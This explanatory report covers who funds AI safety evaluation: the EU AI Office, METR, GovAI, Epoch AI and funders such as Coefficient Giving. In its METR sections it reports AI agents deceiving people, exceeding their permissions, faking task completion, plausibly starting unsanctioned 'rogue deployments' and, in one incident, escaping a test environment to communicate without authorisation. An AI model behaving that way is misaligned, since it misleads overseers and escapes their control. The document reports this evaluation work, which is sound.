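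In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet the duties. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, defines the levels of risk it will accept and tests its models against them. In some cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. The code therefore lets companies set many of their own thresholds, as OpenAI does in its framework, but a regulator can examine the result and demand changes. Meta declined to sign, so it can choose another way to comply, but it is still bound by the law.

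### The AI Office's staff and contracts

The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, counting lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technical experts. Only some work on the safety of general-purpose models, because the office also promotes AI research and industry and coordinates the rest of the AI Act. Comparing that total with AISI's technical staff would greatly overstate Europe's testing capacity.

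The office planned to buy some of that capacity. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth up to €9.08 million in total. Five of the tender's six parts dealt with particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to evaluate AI agents.

At an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro, the tender's maximum is about $10.4 million, close to CAISI's appropriation for one year. The annual total excludes this amount because it was a limit on what the Commission could buy, not a record of spending. The AI Office could probably enforce missed deadlines or missing documents with lawyers and policy staff alone. Proving that a developer's safety tests were inadequate is harder and would require people who can run better tests.

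### Other national institutes

Several other governments have set up safety institutes with smaller or less specific budgets. The figures below are commitments or plans from the governments' own announcements, not audited spending. Conversions use rates of US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar and 88 rupees to the US dollar.

| Country | Institute's host or structure | Official figure | Annual amount |
|---|---|---|---|
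| Canada | Federal government, with research partners | C$50 million over five years | About $7 million |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None included | Not counted |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre | Not counted |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | Not counted |
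| India | Network of research institutions under the IndiaAI Mission | ₹204.6 million over five years for safe and trusted AI | At most $0.5 million |

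## METR and other organisations outside government that test models or design test-based rules

METR, the best-known third-party evaluator, spent $8.2 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what the British government planned to spend on AISI in 2025–26. By August 2026 donors had promised METR about $71 million more, and its main difficulty was hiring. Other non-profits build tests, study safety techniques or design the rules that connect test results to safeguards, but most publish a total that also covers much other work.

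### METR's accounts

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022 as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another research non-profit. The team left ARC at the end of 2023. METR reported spending of $8,234,524 and revenue of $13,639,155 on its tax return for calendar year 2024, which is summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The $5.4 million surplus equals METR's entire net assets at the end of 2024, so this was probably its first full year with separate accounts.

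About half of the spending went on pay, with $1.1 million for executives and $3.0 million for other staff. The full cost of METR's work was probably slightly more than $8.2 million. Six people on the return also received about $458,000 in total from related organisations, most likely ARC.

The return lists $13.6 million in total contributions to METR for 2024, so METR must have recorded at least $3.4 million of its $17 million share of the Audacious Project award in another year, presumably a later one.

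METR almost certainly spends more now. It estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main workstreams (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total, but this was part of an appeal to donors. The $71 million comes from an August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*, which describes it as commitments raised over six months and does not say what period they cover. The annual total excludes both sums and uses the $8.2 million, although that figure is almost two years old.

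Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the $71 million to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million. That would be METR's yearly income only if it could repeat its best fundraising round every six months, and the figure doesn't measure spending. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* put METR's staff at around 35 in 2026 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000. Even if all 35 earned that much, their pay would total $17.6 million a year, which the $71 million in new commitments could cover for about four years.

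METR is growing slowly. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person organisation in April 2026. METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff.

### Who may pay METR

METR names among its donors the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It also receives public money from AISI, and from the EU AI Office under a small contract to help assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR doesn't state how much AISI gives, so the figures for METR and AISI may overlap slightly.

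METR accepts no money from AI companies, no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, and no payment for its risk assessments. The rule on employee donations prevents a company's staff from funding the examination of their own employer. METR's 2024 tax return is consistent with this policy. Donations made up 99.7% of revenue, investment income made up the rest, and METR earned nothing from services.

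METR's ban on money from companies and their employees doesn't stop a company's shareholders from giving. In September 2026, Substack author Kevin Bass accused METR of conflicted funding, claiming that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has invested in Anthropic, supports it indirectly through the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the claim without checking it, and it is unproven. Neither organisation is on METR's published list of funders, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds that have donors of their own. Moskovitz said that a foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them.

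### Free models and computing

AI companies support METR in kind, with free tokens and access to their models, including some they haven't released. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers normally charge customers by the number they use. METR's tests can use many tokens, because an AI agent may work on a single task for hours and METR has to repeat each task several times to get a reliable result.

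US non-profits generally leave donated services out of the revenue on their tax returns, so the $8.2 million probably understates the resources behind METR's testing. AISI's budget may similarly leave out its use of national supercomputers. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but doesn't give their value. Epoch AI, a research group that also tests models, received a $600,000 grant for computing alone in July 2026, which gives some idea of what an evaluator might otherwise have to pay.

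It is debatable whether the tokens count as payment. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and The Indian Express described the companies as giving computing credits in exchange for help with testing. If a company stopped supplying tokens, METR's costs would rise, but it could probably buy its own with its $71 million in new commitments.

METR couldn't buy access to an unreleased model. Its *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR carried out 19 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers let anyone download. METR's donors can protect it from financial pressure, but most of its work still depends on developers' willingness to cooperate.

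### What the Frontier Risk Report found

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, such as how they used those models internally. METR assessed the risk from all the AI agents working inside the four companies in February and March 2026, because an agent can do damage there before the public sees it. An ordinary evaluation examines one model when it is released.

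According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

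The conclusion about ability rests on how much work the agents could already do. They finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent would need those skills to keep a rogue deployment hidden, so METR could set an upper limit on the danger.

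On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. It therefore found it plausible that the agents' motive was closer to cheating on an assignment than to planning to take control. METR also found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the quality of the monitoring varied.

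METR called the report the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, but it did so in a progress report for its supporters, who had reason to welcome the claim. Still, the access was unusual, because four competitors had shared internal information with an outside group of about 30 people. The warning about the coming months held up fairly well. In the Hugging Face attack that July, OpenAI's agents left their isolated test environment and found an unauthorised way to communicate, and hundreds of them eventually took part.

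### RAND, FAR.AI and Epoch AI

METR said it would divide the work on Canary with RAND, with METR studying what AI systems can do as autonomous agents and RAND focusing mainly on how people could misuse them. The roughly $21 million that did not go to METR presumably went to RAND.

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, does evaluations alongside other AI safety research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) covers commitments received during 2025 but does not specify how long the funding lasts. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, support at least 20 fellows annually and hold three workshops a year instead of two. It also planned a technical governance team to develop ways to verify developers' safety claims and help write evidence-based standards.

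Only part of FAR.AI's work is evaluation-based governance. Much of its research looks for weaknesses in AI systems or tries to make them more robust, and its workshops are for the whole field of AI safety. Unlike METR, FAR.AI takes some money connected to the industry. One of its main supporters is the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The field is small, and its organisations sometimes share people. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, was an unpaid director of METR in 2024.

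Epoch AI measures trends in AI and builds benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving, dated October 2026 and labelled as general support, but does not state how many years it covers. The same funder had given Epoch about $25.1 million in eight grants between June 2022 and July 2026, an average of roughly $6 million a year. If the new grant covers three years, it comes to $7.6 million a year, so annual funding may have grown moderately rather than fourfold.

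Epoch is also hard to classify. It says it doesn't lobby, makes no policy recommendations and is neutral on whether AI progress is good. It falls outside both totals under the counting rules because it asks for neither test-based rules nor a halt. But its benchmarks help others judge how capable a model is, and METR worked with it on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. A broader count of evaluation spending would have to include at least some of its budget.

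Epoch's relations with AI companies are also quite different from METR's. It has done paid or collaborative work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it developed FrontierMath with OpenAI. It invests some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a wider portfolio. Epoch defends these arrangements by saying that it discloses research sponsorship, tries to keep full editorial control over what it publishes and learns useful things by working with the people who make decisions about AI. These safeguards are reasonable for research, but owning AI shares would be much harder to defend for an auditor whose verdict could affect a company's share price.

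### How much of GovAI's work concerns evaluation

GovAI, a think tank with its main office in London, studies AI policy, advises governments and companies, and trains people for careers in the field. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff and fellows and 20% on premises and equipment, including fitting out its new office. GovAI ended the year with 40 full-time staff, 17 of them on its research team. Its first audit covered the 2024 accounts, so the 2025 spending figure is self-reported.

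GovAI doesn't break down its spending by subject, so this estimate uses its list of publications. Of the 28 reports and papers from 2025, six deal directly with evaluations or rules based on them. They include a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, a survey of experts on thresholds for advanced AI, and a study of how outsiders could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Including three less clear-cut papers, on forecasting biological risk, measuring the autonomy of AI agents and supervising developers, brings the total to nine. If spending is proportional to publications, evaluation work accounts for 21% to 32% of GovAI's spending, or $2.5 million to $3.8 million.

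This estimate is rough because a short paper may cost much less than a long one, GovAI's researchers wrote many of the papers with people outside GovAI, and part of the budget went on training. GovAI hosted 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, who chose their own research projects. Counting its workstreams gives a similar share, however. Two of the six, risk management and threat modelling, are mainly about tests, thresholds and safeguards. The others cover US policy, economics, the design of regulation and the governance of AI agents, and include subjects far from testing, such as the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

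A laboratory test might show that an AI model helps biology students make a dangerous virus, but a regulator also needs to know how much this raises the risk of an attack. Think tanks can help by estimating that risk. In GovAI's report on bioterrorism, Luca Righetti did this by combining past cases with expert forecasts. Righetti assumed that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

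Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check such forecasts against a record of AI-assisted epidemics. The calculation is most useful for helping a company or government compare the expected harm, which Righetti valued at about $100 billion a year, with the price of a safeguard.

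GovAI has also helped to write rules through Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, who was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. It advises frontier companies on their safety frameworks. Experts in its survey on thresholds generally agreed that several parties should set them, which would limit the freedom companies now have. GovAI therefore probably has more influence on test-based rules than its two or three million dollars of relevant spending would suggest.

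Forethought, which studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, is about a third of GovAI's size. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for 12.93 FTEs, or $5.1 million for 16.02 if it raised enough money to expand. Both budgets come to about $317,000 per FTE. Its topics include the character of AI systems, AI-assisted coups, and space governance. Some of its work, such as research on detecting "secret loyalties" in AI systems, could lead to tests, but that is a small part of the programme. None of its budget counts towards evaluation-based governance.

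| Organisation | Published figure | Type of figure | Annual amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $8.2 million spent in 2024 | Self-reported | $8.2 million |
| METR | About $71 million committed in 2026 | Commitments with no known term | Not counted |
| RAND, for Canary | About $21 million | Award with no known term | Not counted |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million committed in 2025 | Commitments with no known term | Not counted |
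| Epoch AI | $22.7 million granted in October 2026 | Award with no known term | Not counted |
| GovAI | $11.9 million spent in 2025 | Self-reported; evaluation share estimated | $2.5–3.8 million |
| Forethought | $4.1 million or $5.1 million for 2026 | Budget | None |

The amounts counted are a minimum because they exclude the awards without a term. They also exclude Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank.

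### New demand for outside evaluators

Companies and governments are asking for more outside evaluation than these organisations can easily supply. GovAI planned to spend part of 2026 studying how to audit frontier developers, because companies must comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. In June 2026, Google called for audits of frontier models under government supervision, as Hashim (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Six companies also made a voluntary promise in the White House accord to hire outside auditors.

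The largest new commitment came from Anthropic. In an essay that September, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI promised to do something similar.

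Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove certain information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. By contrast, METR had described its early tests as informal pilots and said it had no formal access commitments from developers, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

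UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* described three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks.

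SE Gyges rejected that comparison before the details were public, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had itself disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. The freedom to publish addresses part of this criticism, because Anthropic can no longer simply suppress an unwelcome report. But Anthropic can still dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its inspectors.

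Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which showed how much redaction matters. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

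Outsiders can't properly check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment it could redact anything nonpublic, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. METR probably agreed to these terms before that announcement, since its staff had been at work for months. METR could still state its overall conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them.

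Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, called the arrangement a pilot and expected the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. But they are already about a sixth of METR's workforce. A team of that size at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, more than two-thirds of METR's staff.

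Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard. AI companies recruit the same people and can usually pay them more. They can also offer daily access to the newest models, which Hashim thought might tempt outside experts more than the salary. Embedded evaluators now get some of that access without joining the company, which may make METR's jobs easier to fill.

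## Coefficient Giving and the other large funders

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, more than five times as much as any other private funder. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its largest known grants pay for technical research and measurement, and none of them went to a campaign for a pause or a treaty. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a much smaller funder whose main donor wants restrictions on AI, has been more willing to support such campaigns.

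This comparison counts each dollar at the organisation that finally spends it, so it excludes the funders' totals from both sides. The funders matter because a handful of donors and grantmakers largely determine which organisations can grow.

### How much Coefficient gives

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers and funders from the donation platform Manifund, put Coefficient's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Manifund got the 2025 figure by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund listed 43 worth $85.0 million.

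Judging by its name, the second fund isn't limited to AI, so the sum probably includes some grants for other risks. The sum also omits some AI grants, including the largest Coefficient has ever made, because Coefficient leaves them out of the public lists. It seems to re-date or reclassify others. The second fund's total for 2025 fell by $12 million in the two weeks to 1 October 2026.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new groups start). That description doesn't mention policy research, which the Navigating Transformative AI Fund also supports. If policy grants come on top of the $351 million, a fair estimate for 2025 is roughly $400 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025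 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025. That is more than the public lists show for the entire AI fund, which is another sign that the lists are incomplete.

For 2026, Manifund relied on a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI at Coefficient Giving for many years. At one point Manifund described the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. In September, Coefficient Giving said it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety alone. It separately reported over $150 million in biosecurity grants so far that year.

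Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because starting new organisations takes more of his staff's time per dollar than enlarging old ones. But in August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025. It said it was moving quickly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and because organisations that grow now will be able to use new donors' money later.

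These are commitments rather than annual spending, and many cover several years. Epoch AI's renewal, for example, is $68 million over three years. Epoch lists $22.7 million for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total, so the October grant is probably the first of three yearly payments. If so, Coefficient's yearly support for Epoch has grown nearly fourfold.

Coefficient also gives to global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. About a third of the $1 billion or more that it directed in 2025 went to AI safety. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the total was on track for $2 billion in 2026, which would put the share for AI at about half.

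### What the grants pay for

Evaluation used to receive most of Coefficient's technical grant money, at least according to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post counted $28 million in technical grants for 2024 and classed 68% of that, about $19 million, as funding for evaluations and benchmarks. Berger's letter later put the 2024 total at $46 million, so the post missed about $18 million, probably because Coefficient had not yet published those grants. Depending on what the missing grants paid for, evaluation's real share could have been anywhere from 41% to 80%.

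Technical grants then more than tripled, to $157 million in 2025, so the 2024 share is a poor guide to later years. Coefficient had concluded that better AI models made safety experiments easier, and that the field was now short of money and people rather than useful lines of research. It asked for proposals on several research topics.

The table gives a rough idea of the new pattern, using a sample of seven recipients for which the amount and purpose of Coefficient's 2025–26 grants are on record. It leaves out training and career support, such as a three-year, $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Three entries come from copies of Coefficient's grant records in Longterm Wiki, an online database: FAR.AI (Longterm Wiki, 2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Longterm Wiki, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*), and SeedAI, a policy group (Longterm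 Wiki, *Grant*, 2026).

| Recipient | Amount | Term | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | Other technical work (alignment) |
| Epoch AI, five grants | $79.9 million | Three years for $68 million of it | Evaluation (benchmarks and data) |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Other technical work (AI control) |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million | Three years | Other technical work |
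| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | Two years | Policy research |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Initial grant | Other technical work (mathematics) |
| SeedAI | $1.6 million | Not stated | Evaluation (policy on testing) |

Evaluation accounts for about 23% of the $362 million in the sample, other technical work for 74%, policy research for 3% and advocacy for none. Almost all of the evaluation money is for Epoch, which also tracks data centres and studies economics. Excluding Epoch, evaluation's share is below 1%.

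The other categories are nearly as rough. FAR.AI both tests models and tries to make them safer. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, work close to an evaluator's. The sample excludes a $36 million grant that Smith reported Redwood received in November 2025, because it may overlap with the later grant.

Despite these doubts, the sample suggests that Coefficient's technical funding has shifted. In 2024, Coefficient spent most of its published technical funding on measuring models, but its biggest new grants are mainly for alignment and control, which count towards neither side of this comparison. Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received more than all the other technical recipients in the table combined.

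*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gave no term for the money. The FAR.AI entry gives a three-year term for Coefficient's share, which seems to be most of the total and comes to about $9.6 million a year.

Coefficient does fund some advocacy. It has supported Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies on both present and catastrophic harms from AI but doesn't ask for a halt. Coefficient could also have made unpublished grants to pause campaigns, since even the $160 million for Resolution is missing from its public lists. The sample therefore supports only the conclusion that any funding Coefficient gives to pause and treaty advocacy is probably small compared with its technical grants.

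In a call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving asked for work on the details, advantages and drawbacks of policy options, in forms that include legal analysis, policy reports and technical projects. These terms would exclude a campaign to persuade countries to sign a treaty, though they might allow a study of how countries could verify one.

### Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and others

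Manifund's figures for the other funders are partly estimates, and some money appears twice because the funders give to one another.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
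| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | About $7 million | $33 million |

The columns total about $566 million and $1.85 billion. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, so the field still depends heavily on it, though less than before.

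Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. The $60 million figure comes from a member of its staff. The $200 million figure was a target in hiring material that Longview has since removed, and Longview later said only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger". Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview publicly lists no grants to US lobbying organisations, but it doesn't publish most of its grants, so outsiders can't calculate how much goes to evaluation or advocacy.

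The OpenAI Foundation is even harder to assess. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI that would probably lose value if governments stopped frontier development. This gives it a clear conflict of interest in deciding whether to fund pause campaigns, but without a list of recipients nobody can tell whether that conflict has affected its grants.

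AI companies also finance some evaluation directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its calls for proposals had included the evaluation of AI agents. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect when agents scheme against their users. According to Manifund, the AI Safety Fund now appears to be winding down.

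Two newer funders could make the field less dependent on people with ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, which supports international cooperation on AI and safety work in Asia and Europe, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. In September 2026, German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose topics include international agreements and how to verify them, and the research on verification could help a treaty campaign.

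### Founders Pledge's five grants

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, is far smaller than these funders but explains its choices unusually clearly. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million.

Three of them, or 66% of the money, pay for evaluation:

- FAR.AI received $500,000 to develop tests of manipulation for a group working with the EU AI Office.
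- Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same subject.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results in a common format. CAISI already uses the coalition's data standard.

Founders Pledge argued that regulators had gained the authority to test frontier models before they had the means. Without suitable tests and comparable results, it wrote, legal mandates create "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". Earlier work by FAR.AI gives this some support. It found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

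The other two grants went to coordination and communications. Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, received $301,600 to run groups in which about 130 organisations share information and align their strategies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the UK's position on AI safety, including AISI, when Founders Pledge thought political support was weakening.

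The last grant pays for advocacy, but it belongs with evaluation-based governance because its purpose is to protect an institution that tests models. Founders Pledge is evidently willing to pay for persuasion, but it doesn't explain why none of the five grants went to a group that wants a halt.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He wants both constructive uses of AI and ways to restrict it, including speed limits, liability laws, data centre certification, committees with veto power, and off-switches. SFF has supported several advocacy groups, and in 2025 it offered to match up to $1.3 million in donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt.

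The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has part-time evaluators, called recommenders, who propose how to divide its money. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) named nine of that year's twelve recommenders. Two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People who favour a halt therefore have a say at SFF, which probably makes it easier for pause campaigns to be taken seriously there.

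SFF published its recommendations for 2026 on 30 September. After later revisions, they totaled $63.13 million in 115 grants, compared with $34.33 million in 88 grants the year before. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million, almost the same as in 2025. Nearly all of the growth comes from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who is paying $29.03 million.

SFF runs three tracks with separate recommenders. It designed the Main Track to be the largest, with an estimated $10–20 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), and expected the Freedom Track to distribute $2–4 million. In this round, the Main Track received $13.49 million and the Freedom Track received $31.22 million. These totals don't show how much went to pause and treaty advocacy, because recommenders in any track can support a campaign, a laboratory or a research group.

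Some grants that the recommenders wanted were never made. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers SFF's rounds, wrote in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company also asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. It has not disclosed which grants it dropped, so it is unclear whether any were for pause campaigns.

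Tallinn, who wants speed limits and off-switches, has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for frontier companies that inspect one another before releasing models, under independent supervision. He evidently sees some use in evaluations too, so even his giving isn't confined to one approach.

He and Moskovitz are supporting Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent supporter of a halt. It had published no grants by 1 November. Its choices could noticeably change the balance of funding, because even a tenth of that money would be a large sum for a pause campaign.

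### Why advocacy receives less

American charity law is the most concrete obstacle. Donations to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code are tax-deductible, but the charity can spend only a limited part of its budget on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby much more freely, but its donors get no deduction. Many foundations, donor-advised funds and workplace matching schemes can't easily give to 501(c)(4) organisations, or choose not to. By one rough estimate, those channels account for 38% of American giving.

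Lobbying law is only part of the explanation, however. It limits charities' attempts to influence legislation, but they can still tell the public that superintelligence is dangerous. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) charity, so foundations can give to it. Funders can also support lobbying legally, as Coefficient has done by helping to finance both the charitable and the lobbying work of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

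Doubts about whether advocacy can succeed probably matter more. Coefficient Giving's letter describes "a diversified approach to AI giving" and a preference for work that seems good across many possible futures. Evaluations fit this fairly well, since governments could use the results whether alignment turns out easy or hard. A campaign for a ban would help mainly if alignment is hard and several governments can agree to stop.

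Diversification is also a reason to fund some pause advocacy, because it could be most valuable if the other grants fail. Coefficient would need a further reason to leave it out, such as a belief that a ban is nearly impossible or that the campaigns do harm. It gives no such reason in its September post, which doesn't mention pause or treaty campaigns. Some supporters of pause advocacy also doubt that a pause is feasible. One donor who gave mainly to PauseAI US in 2024 later wrote that he didn't expect a pause to work but supported it as the least bad plan available.

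Berger gave a more practical case for the present mix in his interview with Smith. He argued that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, so philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate. Regulators could later hire those experts. This is a strong reason to fund evaluators and technical researchers, but it isn't an argument against campaigning, which could make governments ready sooner.

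Another common objection is that advocacy can backfire by turning AI safety into a partisan issue or producing a bad law, and Congress rarely repeals a law completely. A clumsy first meeting may also make a legislator less willing to listen to the next group. SFF's administrators have stated a version of this concern. According to Manifund, they don't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend grants for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The usual reply is that AI will become partisan anyway, and that careful advocates can limit the damage.

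Coefficient has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million since January 2026, and it says its staff's time is the main limit on its work. Pause groups as small as ControlAI are also poor candidates for grants of that size. But Coefficient creates recipients when it thinks the field needs them. It approved $10 million for Tsimerman, a mathematician with a Fields Medal, 12 days after their first conversation, and its new programme for founders can provide $200 million or more. Earlier funding decisions are therefore partly why there are few large advocacy groups.

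Critics offer another explanation, that the funders are too close to the AI companies. Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, although he says a foundation now holds the shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. Smith called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to receive much of the money they give away after the company goes public. A successful campaign to halt frontier development would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares and therefore Coefficient's future income.

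Berger denied that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said it lacked the personal stakes of other players. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would donate any shares from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reported that the aim was to keep Coefficient's policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect. The rule is useful but narrow, because it covers investments that Coefficient expects to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, but not the shares that its donors own.

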